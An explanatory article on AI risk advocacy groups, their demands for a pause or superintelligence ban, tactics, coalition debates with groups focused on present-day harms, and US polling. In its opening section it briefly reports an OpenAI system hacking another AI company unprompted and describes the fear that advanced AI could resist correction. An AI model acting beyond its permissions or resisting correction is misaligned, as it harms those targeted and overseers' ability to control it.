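# Political strategy and coalition-building in AI risk advocacy

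## Who campaigns on AI risk, and what do they ask for?

An AI risk campaign is an organised effort to win public and political support for limits on advanced artificial intelligence because it could have catastrophic effects. Such campaigns were rare before 2023. By late 2026 the field included both activists who block office doors in San Francisco and Washington nonprofits led by a former congressman or a former Republican campaign manager. These groups share roughly the same fear, but their demands range from binding safety standards to a permanent ban on a whole class of technology.

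### Why some people fear a catastrophe

Engineers build a modern AI system by running an automated training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system does well at the tasks they set. Nobody can yet inspect those numbers and be sure how the system will act in a new situation. This uncertainty is mostly a nuisance with a chatbot, but campaigners worry about later systems that plan and act better than people do. If one of those systems pursued an aim its makers never intended, it might also be able to stop them from correcting it. Campaigners also say that competition increases the danger, because a company or country that stops to check its work may fall behind one that does not.

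Catastrophic risk means the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of a global disaster, including human extinction. People who take it seriously still disagree about its size. The organisers of a march in Washington hold that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, *March to Stop Superintelligence*). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4 (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Amodei's phrase could cover outcomes well short of extinction, so the two views are further apart than they sound. Campaigners can also point to recent incidents. In July 2026 an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company on its own, a small but real case, well short of catastrophe,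 of an AI system doing serious things that nobody asked it to do.

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all kinds of intellectual work. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, defines it similarly in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. ControlAI, a campaign group that works in Britain and the United States, instead defines it as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". Some groups speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as a person in all areas. They expect AGI to come before superintelligence.

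Present-day harms, as distinct from catastrophic risks, are damage from AI already in use or close at hand, such as job losses, deepfakes, harm to children or pollution from data centres. One of the field's oldest disputes is whether a campaign against catastrophe should also address these harms.

### From an open letter to a field of groups

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, but no company paused. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, objected that six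 months was far too short and that the pause should be indefinite. Timnit Gebru, who studies the ethics of AI, and others objected that the letter focused on science fiction and neglected harms that people were already suffering.

The letter also gave the field its central idea, the pause. Campaigners have since dropped the six-month limit and now use the word to mean a halt to training more powerful general AI systems until developers meet stated safety conditions, usually under an international treaty.

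Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, the group's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later it coordinated protests across thirteen countries. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by Matilda da Rui and PauseAI's current chief executive, Maxime Fournes, reports that the group built an organised presence in more than 15 countries on about $600,000 over three years. That is very little money, and the crowds have been small too. In February 2026, around 300 people joined a London march that PauseAI UK organised with a group focused on existing harms. PauseAI UK described it as the largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI.

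Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US after the 2023 letter. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore*, she writes that she saw an approach she could take on "that wasn't being tried". Outsiders easily confuse PauseAI US with PauseAI, because the names are similar and because PauseAI lists Elmore among the heads of its national chapters. Da Rui and Fournes nonetheless call PauseAI US "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach".

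ControlAI began in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, it first campaigned to stop the summit from endorsing "responsible scaling policies", the rules companies set for themselves about adding safeguards as their models grow stronger. ControlAI saw these policies as permission to keep building without limits.

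Stop AI followed in 2024 in Oakland, California. It adopted civil disobedience (open, non-violent law-breaking as protest). Police have arrested members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares this approach to that of the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, and contrasts it with the older habit in AI safety of working quietly with companies, research centres and think tanks.

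Other groups focus on Washington. Brad Carson, a former congressman, and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded Americans for Responsible Innovation in late 2023 to work on present-day harms, national security and emerging risks together. Brendan Steinhauser founded the Alliance for Secure AI in 2025. He was an early organiser in the conservative Tea Party movement and ran campaigns for several Republican members of Congress. The group began with advertisements tailored to different political audiences and now also writes a weekly brief for policymakers and their staff. Humans in Control started in January 2026 and wants to make AI safeguards a meaningful issue in the 2028 US election.

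### What the groups demand

The simplest way to compare the demands is to ask which systems each one would stop.

PauseAI wants to stop the development of more powerful AI models. Its published proposal (PauseAI, 2024) set the limit at GPT-4. The limit covered any model that had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), used more than 10^25 computing operations in training, or was expected to be more capable than GPT-4. A new international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would have to approve large training runs and new releases. Narrow tools, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt. Today's leading models are far more capable than GPT-4, so a limit at that level would now mean a rollback as much as a pause. In its *Theory of Change*, PauseAI asks more loosely for a global halt to "frontier" development until people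 know how to do it safely and under democratic control. This wording is less likely to become outdated, but it leaves open what counts as the frontier.

PauseAI does not expect any country to hold back alone for long, because rivals would gain. It therefore wants a treaty, and cites the bans on blinding laser weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals as precedents. It also sees a possible route to a pause through the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for AI training, TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI argues that if any one of these companies stopped, the whole industry would have to pause. PauseAI US also calls for a treaty, and supports federal and state safeguards in the meantime.

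ControlAI asks for a global prohibition on superintelligence, which in principle would not affect today's products. It does not support measures that fail to address extinction, and gives moratoriums on data centres as an example. Those moratoriums are popular with many people who dislike AI for other reasons. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement called for a similar prohibition, to last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and strong public support for building it.

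Stop AI wants to reverse much more of AI's development. In a proposal it circulated in 2025, it calls on governments to destroy every general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, disband the companies devoted to making them, and ban such models permanently. It would later lower the cap on training computation to 10^12 operations. That number looks like a mistake, because the proposal compares it with the speed of a 2011 IBM computer, which is measured in operations per second, whereas the cap is a total. A recent phone can perform 10^12 operations in about a second, so the rule would outlaw practically every neural network in use. Stop AI accepts disruption on this scale and says that "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction". It also wants to ban mass surveillance by AI and all AI-generated images, video, audio and text, so its programme covers present-day harms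 as well as extinction.

The Washington groups ask for less, or did until recently. On 16 September 2026 a coalition wrote to the leaders of the US Senate to ask for mandatory safety standards set by government, independent evaluation of advanced models, and a national minimum that leaves states free to pass stricter laws. With the last request, the coalition opposes federal preemption, a national rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter. Its signatories include the Alliance, the Future of Life Institute and Humans in Control, along with bodies that have no special interest in extinction, such as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. The letter does not call for a pause, but it presents its standards as a minimum, and the Future of Life Institute wants to go further and prohibit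 superintelligence.

Eight weeks later the Alliance went further. With Public Citizen and two other nonprofits, it sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company in a San Francisco court. Swenson reported that the plaintiffs want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models. They argue that the companies violate California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. The Alliance, known for moderate proposals, was now seeking something very like a pause, at least for those five companies.

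| Group | Main demand | Usual tactics | Stance on parties | Law-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Ban on superintelligence until science and public agree | Open letters, polls, lobbying | Seeks signatories on left and right | Not among its methods |
| PauseAI | Global halt to frontier AI development, by treaty | Protests, volunteer lobbying, local groups | Neutral | Not among its methods |
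| PauseAI US | The same, plus federal and state safeguards | Local groups, petitions, meetings with lawmakers | Open to "all political affiliations" | Not among its methods |
| ControlAI | Global ban on superintelligence | Briefings, media work, messages from constituents | "Strictly non-partisan" | Not among its methods |
| Stop AI | Permanent ban on AGI; destruction of existing general models | Blockades, sit-ins, protests | Backs no party in its proposal | Yes, openly, but never violence |
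| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Binding federal safety standards | Policy advocacy, joint letters | Bipartisan | Not among its methods |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Binding standards; in court, a halt to new models | Advertising, policy briefs, a lawsuit | Bipartisan | Not among its methods |

### Briefing, organising and disrupting

The tactics in the table reflect different ideas about why governments have not acted. A group that briefs officials assumes they lack information. ControlAI, for example, reports that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligence or its risks, and that it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024.

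Da Rui and Fournes think that informing politicians is not enough to make them act. They imagine an expert from ControlAI giving an excellent briefing to a member of the European Parliament. She more or less believes it but does nothing, because acting would mean a fight with an industry her government is courting, and none of her voters has ever raised the subject. In a second version of the story, she has heard from constituents for six months before the same briefing, and acting on it is now politically feasible. She has a constituency for the issue, meaning voters who care about it enough for politicians to notice and to fear losing them. Their one real example is Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who told PauseAI at a conference in Brussels that she agreed with it but needed more public support. One politician's remark is weak evidence, and the essay is partly an appeal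 for funds, but the argument explains why PauseAI spends its time on local groups and letter-writing and mostly leaves drafting policy to others.

Disruptive protest aims to make an opponent's business harder and the subject hard to ignore. Stop AI planned to block the entrance gate of OpenAI's office with a sit-in on 21 October 2024. Its members have held different views of what such action could achieve. According to the Stop AI proposal, a small group that repeatedly barricaded offices and data centres could "very easily" halt the development of AGI. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, an organiser of the October action hoped more modestly to be a nuisance to the company and draw public attention, after which many other communities would have to join in.

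Da Rui and Fournes classify campaign groups using a scheme from Bill Moyer, a strategist of social movements. Moyer distinguished between "change agents", who organise ordinary citizens, "rebels", who force an issue onto the agenda through defiance, and "reformers", who work inside institutions. Da Rui and Fournes call PauseAI a change agent and say its protests are meant to show how many people care. They call ControlAI a reformer, which fits only in part because the group also organises voters. By mid-2026 it had helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to US officials and was setting up local chapters.

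### Charities, advocacy groups and political committees

US law also limits what a campaign may do. Charities fall under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income, and in return the charities may not support or oppose candidates for public office and may lobby only within limits. "Social welfare" organisations, under section 501(c)(4), may lobby without limit and may back candidates as long as this is not their main activity, but their donors generally get no deduction. Political committees exist to influence elections. One kind, the super PAC, may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate its spending with candidates.

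PauseAI US and the Alliance for Secure AI are 501(c)(3) charities, which cannot endorse candidates, so their refusal to take sides in elections is partly a condition of their tax status. But the law does not require them to stick to one issue or to court both parties. ControlAI is a company limited by guarantee in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, according to its *About Us* page. US law would let it support candidates within limits, so its non-partisan rule is more clearly a choice.

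People who want to fund efforts to elect candidates who favour AI safety have to do so through other organisations. By October 2026 they were doing this on a large scale. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described pro-safety political action committees as a major funding force in the midterm elections.

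## Why do some campaigns stay single-issue and non-partisan?

A single-issue campaign organises around one demand and takes no position on other political questions. A non-partisan campaign has no ties to any party and welcomes supporters of all of them. Campaigns are often both, but they can be one without the other. Humans in Control, for example, seeks support from voters of every party but campaigns on jobs, data centres, child safety, scams and surveillance as well as on AI that people cannot control. PauseAI is both single-issue and non-partisan, and its case is the easiest to examine because it has explained its reasons at length.

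### Why PauseAI organises around one demand

PauseAI's argument begins with a lawmaker who is convinced of AI's risks but does nothing because she hears nothing from voters. Da Rui and Fournes think politicians also take a risk when they voice an unusual opinion. They compare this to a pattern Fournes noticed while working in quantitative finance, where fund managers usually keep their clients if every fund loses money that year, but not if only theirs does. They think a large, respectable movement would make the opinion safer to voice.

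PauseAI gives a different diagnosis on its website, saying that most people already want AI to slow down and that the core problem is politicians' lack of information and "emotional internalization". If so, good briefings would solve much of the problem. Da Rui and Fournes instead think the problem is that nobody has organised the public's concern. Both accounts could be partly true, but they imply different uses of money and volunteers.

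PauseAI UK uses the American sugar lobby as one example of what success looks like. It quotes a politician who got calls for five weeks from people who made pumps, plugs or boxes for sugar producers. PauseAI UK wants every British MP to have 20 of its volunteers among their constituents.

Governments do sometimes act on AI without organised public pressure. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, pointed to the US administration's ban on Fable, an Anthropic model, which no visible group of voters had demanded. Fournes conceded the point and narrowed his claim to a binding international pause. He expects that to need public pressure because it would harm the interests of both a powerful industry and the governments that hope to gain from that industry. He added that a later president could lift a ban like the one on Fable as quickly as it was imposed. The narrower claim is more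 plausible but hard to test, because no group of governments has yet tried to agree such a pause.

Da Rui and Fournes think a pause needs five conditions:

1. a public mandate visible enough that signing a treaty helps a leader politically
2. enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible course
3. enough political will in several major powers that staying out looks unattractive
4. a technical and legal framework that is ready to use
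5. the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action

PauseAI says its work helps build a public mandate, political will and readiness for a sudden event. It leaves shaping elite opinion and designing treaties mostly to scientists and policy organisations.

Political will in the major powers looks like the weakest of these claims. In mid-2026 PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia, and PauseAI US is independent of it. One commenter who broadly liked the strategy gave this as the main reason for not donating, and guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if it started with American policymakers rather than Australian ones. PauseAI volunteers in Australia replied that countries outside the US-China rivalry can offer terms that neither government would have to treat as surrender. Neither side had evidence about the size of the effect.

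The readiness for a sudden event is based on an idea from Mark and Paul Engler, who write about protest movements. In what they call a "moment of the whirlwind", a movement has a brief opening and far more people join in than usual. Waging Nonviolence (2025) argues that trigger events mostly amplify movements that already exist, as the Chernobyl disaster did for the anti-nuclear movement. If that is right, it makes sense to build chapters before there is a crowd to fill them, but the plan still depends on an event that nobody can schedule. By mid-2026, PauseAI had used its rapid-response system once, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, and the only result it reports is that volunteers found the messages useful.

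Some campaigns make a single demand because they need to move quickly and be visible. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". A pause fits on a placard, and a lawmaker who receives 200 letters can see that the writers all want the same thing. Da Rui and Fournes call the pause an instrument and say they would back a better one if it emerged. Fournes adds that the same voters could later push for red lines, an international agency or ways of verifying an agreement.

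In practice, PauseAI UK applies the single-issue rule loosely. It also campaigns for a law to make AI developers liable for harm, and has proposed that Britain's AI Security Institute receive reports of cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. It justifies such measures as useful in themselves and as a way to gain influence.

The demand also puts some people off. Fournes says figures such as Yoshua Bengio deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle-ground position. The commenter from CeSIA wondered why the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence had attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. Fournes blamed PauseAI's smaller budget and network, which probably explain much of the gap.

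### Two models of how movements work

Besides the change agent, the rebel and the reformer, Bill Moyer's scheme includes the citizen, who understands the problem and treats worry about it as normal. Moyer held that a lasting movement needs all four roles at once, and tends to stall when one is missing or crowds out the others. Da Rui and Fournes count science communicators and senior researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton as citizens, because these people make the concern respectable. They count groups that draw on general hostility to AI as rebels.

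PauseAI can use Moyer's framework to explain why it can leave treaty drafting to others. The framework also gives PauseAI a reason to avoid looking like a rebel, since ordinary people may hide their worries if everyone who voices them sounds like a saboteur. Da Rui and Fournes admit that the framework is a practitioner's rule of thumb. It describes a sensible division of labour, but they can't use it to judge whether PauseAI does its share well.

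Charles Tilly, who studied social movements, named four qualities that impress political leaders: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Worthiness means the participants come across as serious people. Unity means they want the same thing, and commitment means they will go to some trouble for it.

Da Rui and Fournes use Tilly to answer the common doubt that clumsy letters from amateur lobbyists persuade nobody. They argue that politicians care more about the volume of letters and the effort behind them than about the prose. An inexperienced letter-writer still adds to the numbers and shows commitment, while seasoned volunteers who meet politicians in person supply most of the worthiness. PauseAI's email service, Activoice, complicates this a little because it lets a supporter write to a representative in under a minute. That should increase the numbers, but such a quick message shows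 less commitment than one that takes an evening.

A group like PauseAI faces a bigger tension in Tilly's list, between numbers and unity. The quickest way to raise numbers is to admit people with other worries about AI, but those people may weaken the group's unity. Most of PauseAI's rules are attempts to manage this problem.

### The rules and how PauseAI enforces them

PauseAI lists "No partisan politics" among its published values. It argues that people are tribal and bundle their opinions into left and right, that AI safety is "not that partisan (yet)", and that members should help keep it that way. Members may hold any other political views as long as those views do not distract from the common goal. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) support the premise for now. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and say that AI has not become strongly polarising.

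Da Rui and Fournes also have a practical reason to stay non-partisan. They want to reach critical mass in two to three years and doubt that a movement can grow that fast on one side of politics. PauseAI UK says that many of its members had never campaigned before, and it uses a measured tone partly to attract more people like them.

Another of PauseAI's published values is "Diversity in risks, uniformity in desires". One member may fear extinction and another may fear hacking or damage to democracy, provided both want a pause. PauseAI is therefore single-issue in demanding a pause, but fairly relaxed about members' reasons for wanting one. ControlAI is stricter and insists on extinction as the reason. PauseAI also tells members that using AI is fine, and says it wants no "purity spirals". Its volunteers use AI to translate the website.

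In March 2026, PauseAI Global, the central organisation, adopted a charter that makes PauseAI a federation (PauseAI Global, 2026). Local groups and national chapters share a mission, values and a message, but otherwise run their own work. The charter states that PauseAI is not against technology and does not want AI development to stop permanently. A new local group needs approval from its national chapter or the central organising director before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on its website.

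PauseAI backs this up with several other controls. Chapters may add to the founding documents but may not contradict them, and every member signs a code of conduct. The central organisation licenses the brand to chapters and can revoke the licence. Local groups pass regional press enquiries to their national chapter, and important or national enquiries go to the central communications director. PauseAI's web page about national groups describes a looser arrangement, in which those groups are responsible for national media outreach and typically have their own sites, social media accounts and legal entities. By mid-2026 the central team had not finished bringing the chapters' domains and accounts under its control, so it could not yet fully cut off a chapter that broke the rules.

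None of this reaches PauseAI US, although a commenter on the essay warned that whatever either group does will reflect on the other.

### Whether to march with people who have other worries

Coalitions were new to AI risk advocacy. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes an older belief that a small group of very clever people with enough money could solve the problem quietly and without anyone's permission. The march in London on 28 February 2026 deliberately broke with that approach. PauseAI called it the "first-ever coalition march of AI activist groups" in one invitation.

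PauseAI UK's main partner was Pull the Plug, a British group only a few months old. Its founders are Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who co-founded Extinction Rebellion. The group wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that the march peaked at 300 people and that Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen. An Extinction Rebellion volunteer later wrote of "thousands" of marchers, which the other counts do not support.

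The partners advertised the day in different terms. PauseAI asked the head of every AI company to support a "pause in principle", meaning they would accept a pause if all their rivals also stopped and independent auditors checked. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would. In *March Against The Machines* (2026), Pull the Plug said that people's lives were losing their creativity, security and connection because of a few tech companies.

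The crowd was just as mixed. Transformer's reporter met people worried about water use in data centres, and picture-book authors and illustrators with a flag describing AI as "the thief of everything". A musician wanted a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI. One speaker, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Fournes told the crowd that people with very different concerns had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down".

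Da Rui and Fournes write that, at the assembly after the march, people who had come because of present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". A marcher who commented on their essay disputes this, saying that people sat in groups of about eight and shared their concerns, someone read out a long combined list, and probably nobody changed their mind. The marcher also complained that one PauseAI speech during the march did not mention extinction at all. PauseAI's invitation shows that the organisers had chosen the demand for a pause beforehand, which supports the marcher on one point.

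Some people from the other camp adopted the demand as their own. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), the volunteer who marched as a mother and creative worker wrote, "We were asking for a pause." The march is fair evidence that groups with different fears can agree on a demand and turn out together, but there is much less evidence that marching together changes what anyone fears most.

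PauseAI took a similar approach in its 2026 jobs campaign. Its *AI is not just coming for your job* opens with AI companies' stated aim of automating most valuable work, moves on to machines that decide who gets a loan or bail, and ends with systems that could escape human control and cause extinction. The demand is still a pause. Chapters collect stories from workers, parents and patients, and look for allies in unions and student groups. Da Rui and Fournes report that the French chapter held demonstrations in three cities at once, recruited six partner organisations and prompted an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers. The campaign aimed to move people from concern about jobs to concern about catastrophic risk, but these figures measure only activity, and nobody has published a count of how many people made that shift.

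Even without such campaigns, many recruits arrive with other priorities. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. The chapter responds by keeping its message to politicians and journalists on extinction. When someone raises data centres, its members try to stick to the facts and then return to extinction. The estimate is one person's impression of one small chapter, but it fits Transformer's reporting from London.

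The best reason for campaigns to accept so many people with other priorities is that warnings about extinction seem to be a poor way to recruit supporters. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology founder new to the field, describes a trial by Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest. In March 2026, the group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction scored 14, the lowest of all. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach and colleagues, also argues for starting with harms closer to people's daily lives.

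The founder sees the same pattern in real behaviour, contrasting the 300 people in London with a petition of more than 1,800 names that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition is much easier than marching, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. A person who acts over a local data centre may also have no interest in a treaty. That could be a good reason for PauseAI to choose jobs over the environment even though jobs scored lower, because a company's plan to replace workers leads naturally to the subject of machines that outperform people, while water use is usually a local planning matter.

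PauseAI UK expects to grow faster than groups that focus on existing harms, because it thinks each advance in AI will make more people afraid of the next one. It treats job losses and autonomous weapons both as serious problems and as a "stepping stone" towards extinction.

This invites a charge of manipulation. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from a supporter of AI, expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. PauseAI's jobs campaign is not very vulnerable to this charge because its public text mentions extinction. A campaign that talked only about jobs while its leaders worried only about extinction would be harder to defend.

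### Would a broad movement still want the same thing?

An illustrator and someone campaigning about extinction risk from AI can protest under the same slogan but want quite different laws. A pause on training stronger general models would not compensate anyone whose drawings are in the training data, or close a noisy data centre that runs today's systems.

The disagreement would matter most when the time came to end a pause. People who fear losing control of AI would let development resume once someone proved it safe. People who fear for their jobs would have little reason to agree, because they would still oppose a safe, obedient system that does their work.

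PauseAI requires its members to support its demand, but not to share the same reasons for it. That seems workable while the movement is trying to get a pause started. But da Rui and Fournes also expect the movement to keep a policy in place after it passes, and by then its members could be working toward different goals.

A related worry is that the movement will drift into general hostility to AI. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, warned that the field was "summoning spirits it cannot control". There is plenty of anger about AI, and *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) describes a year in which people who cared a lot about AI no longer necessarily knew a lot about it.

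Da Rui and Fournes watch for warning signs such as chapters whose messages diverge from the campaign's core values and supporters who start to describe themselves as anti-technology. They believe the brand licence would let them reverse a takeover of a chapter, but a reputation as Luddites would take much longer to lose. PauseAI UK sees its name as a further safeguard because it commits the group to demanding a pause even when a softer demand would be more popular.

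These controls apply only to what chapters publish, not to partner groups or guest speakers, and they cannot change what half of the recruits care about. The more convincing reply is that the anger will grow whatever PauseAI does. The commenter from CeSIA thought some public movement on AI was unavoidable, and preferred one centred on catastrophic risk to one built only around labour or copyright. This is a good argument for having a group like PauseAI, but it does not settle how closely that group should work with the others.

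### Could someone else take over the demand?

Another danger is that people with more political skill could take over the movement. In the comments under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a user called TsviBT passed on an argument from a private group chat that campaigners are gathering a lot of political will but are not experienced political operators. According to this argument, experienced operators tend to take control of such movements, and there is no reason to expect them to share the founders' goals.

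The argument used the Interstate Commerce Commission as a historical example. The United States created the commission to protect the public from the railroads, but the railroads may have ended up using it to suppress competition. In the AI version, the leading companies form a sham self-regulatory body and get it a seat on the panel that decides which research is allowed. The panel then forbids everyone else's research but lets the companies continue theirs under an exception for "safety research", so the public ends up with a cartel and the danger remains.

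Another commenter replied that this could happen to any attempt at regulation, however quietly it began. The commenter added that the outcome would count against a movement only if it were worse than having no rules, and that even a cartel might race less than an open market. TsviBT, who supports campaigning for a halt, answered that private negotiation is somewhat better protected from a takeover than a public movement is.

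PauseAI's leaders think a single, precise demand makes tampering easier to spot. They contrast their plan with Occupy Wall Street, which in their view shared a grievance but had no clear request. They also expect non-partisanship to stop any one party from drawing away a large part of the membership. A PauseAI Australia director gave an example of the vigilance they hope for. When a volunteer proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI, a colleague with experience of climate campaigning explained within minutes how companies could abuse them, as they have with greenwashing.

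The story is encouraging on a small scale, but in a real treaty the damage would probably come through an exception in the detailed text, which PauseAI leaves to other organisations. PauseAI UK's version of the plan calls for an international agency that would control any superhuman AI before release and could use that AI to enforce the agreement. Large groups of countries could veto a release, which offers some protection, but anyone who captured the agency would still gain far more power than the railroads ever had.

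### The case for a wider programme

Some people who share PauseAI's fears think it has chosen the wrong kind of politics, and that AI risk belongs in a larger fight over who holds power and who profits. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* argues that a populist movement is coming anyway, so safety advocates should help steer it and accept some "ideological discomfort" about their allies. Its example is Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, who worked with white supremacists against Putin. Its proposed slogan, "AI by and for the people", is meant to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats.

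A more progressive version starts from inequality. The technology founder argues that AI's wealth is going to a very small group while the costs fall on people who benefit least. On this view, economic anger could give AI safety a force that warnings about extinction have not. This argument need not be limited to the left, since Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders both proposed in June 2026 that the American public should own stakes in AI companies.

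The founder also has a precedent for starting with a more immediate harm. After the death of Molly Russell, a British girl whom Instagram had shown harmful material, public anger about children and social media helped produce the Online Safety Act. That law went well beyond the original complaint, and ministers have since extended it, including to AI chatbots. A similar approach could give a regulator real power over AI companies, but a treaty that stops them from training new models would be harder to reach this way.

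A wider programme would bring allies who already have members, money and experience. It would also require positions on taxes, ownership and other issues, and each position would drive away some people who agree with the campaign on little except the danger of AI. British polling suggests that a campaign aligned with one party could also lose worried voters who favour another. *UK AI Compass* reports that the voters leaving the governing Labour Party are the ones most worried about AI. Those who have given up on the system tend towards Reform UK, on the right, while those who think it can still be fixed tend towards the Greens.

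That is a good reason to stay non-partisan, but a much weaker reason to stay single-issue. The founder wants to lead with present-day harms but also warns that AI safety will lose its cross-party support if one party adopts it as a cause. Humans in Control is trying this combination, with volunteer teams in the states likely to vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries. In August 2026 it said it was too early to know whether those volunteers would stay and build teams of their own.

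## Do voters divide by party over AI risk?

Non-partisan campaigns assume that supporters of every party can share their concern, which is mostly true in the United States. Republicans are about as likely as Democrats to think AI is risky, and most people in both parties want rules for the companies that build it. But Democrats worry more intensely, and the parties disagree about working with other countries, which a treaty would require.

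News stories often conflate worry about AI, support for regulation, support for a pause or ban, and how much the issue matters when people vote. A person can fear AI, want safety tests, oppose a pause, and vote based on grocery prices.

### Worry about AI

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent US surveys and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five. In Pew's survey, 52% of people were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer.

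The party gap depends heavily on how serious a concern the pollster asks about. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 85% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks "very serious". These results are compatible because "at least somewhat risky" is easy to agree with and covers both mild and serious concern.

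The partisan gap is smaller on extinction. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 70% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The 17% who were "almost certain" it could were split equally between the two groups.

Present-day harms can divide the parties more than extinction risk does. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 57% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans opposed new data centres in their area. Employed Democrats were also more worried than employed Republicans about losing work to AI. A campaign that talks only about extinction may therefore stay non-partisan more easily, though it may find recruiting harder.

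Americans who fear AI do not all share the campaigns' main concern. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and only 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own, which is the danger most AI risk campaigns put first.

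*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked 1,800 Americans about AI and job losses, losing control over their lives, military escalation and threats to humanity's existence. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others (Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.82). Someone who joins a coalition because of jobs may therefore already be open to the argument about extinction.

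### Regulation

Very few Americans want the government to leave AI alone. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), from May, only 13% of Trump voters did, while about three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to follow. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of likely voters, found that large majorities of both parties put safety ahead of innovation.

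According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about 8 in 10 adults think it is extremely or very important that the government keeps AI under human control, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans. Republicans care more about competing with China, and Democrats care more about the environment.

A Fox News (2026) poll in May produced the least favorable result for treaty advocates. Voters split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, and six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently. Some Republicans might be more open to an agreement that also bound China, which the question did not describe.

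### A pause, or a ban on superintelligence

Support for pausing AI development varied with the wording of the question in two polls from September 2026. Politico asked more than 2,000 adults whether AI was now advanced enough that development should pause, or whether companies should keep building because of the potential benefits. Landymore reports that 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four answers about what US companies should do, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down.

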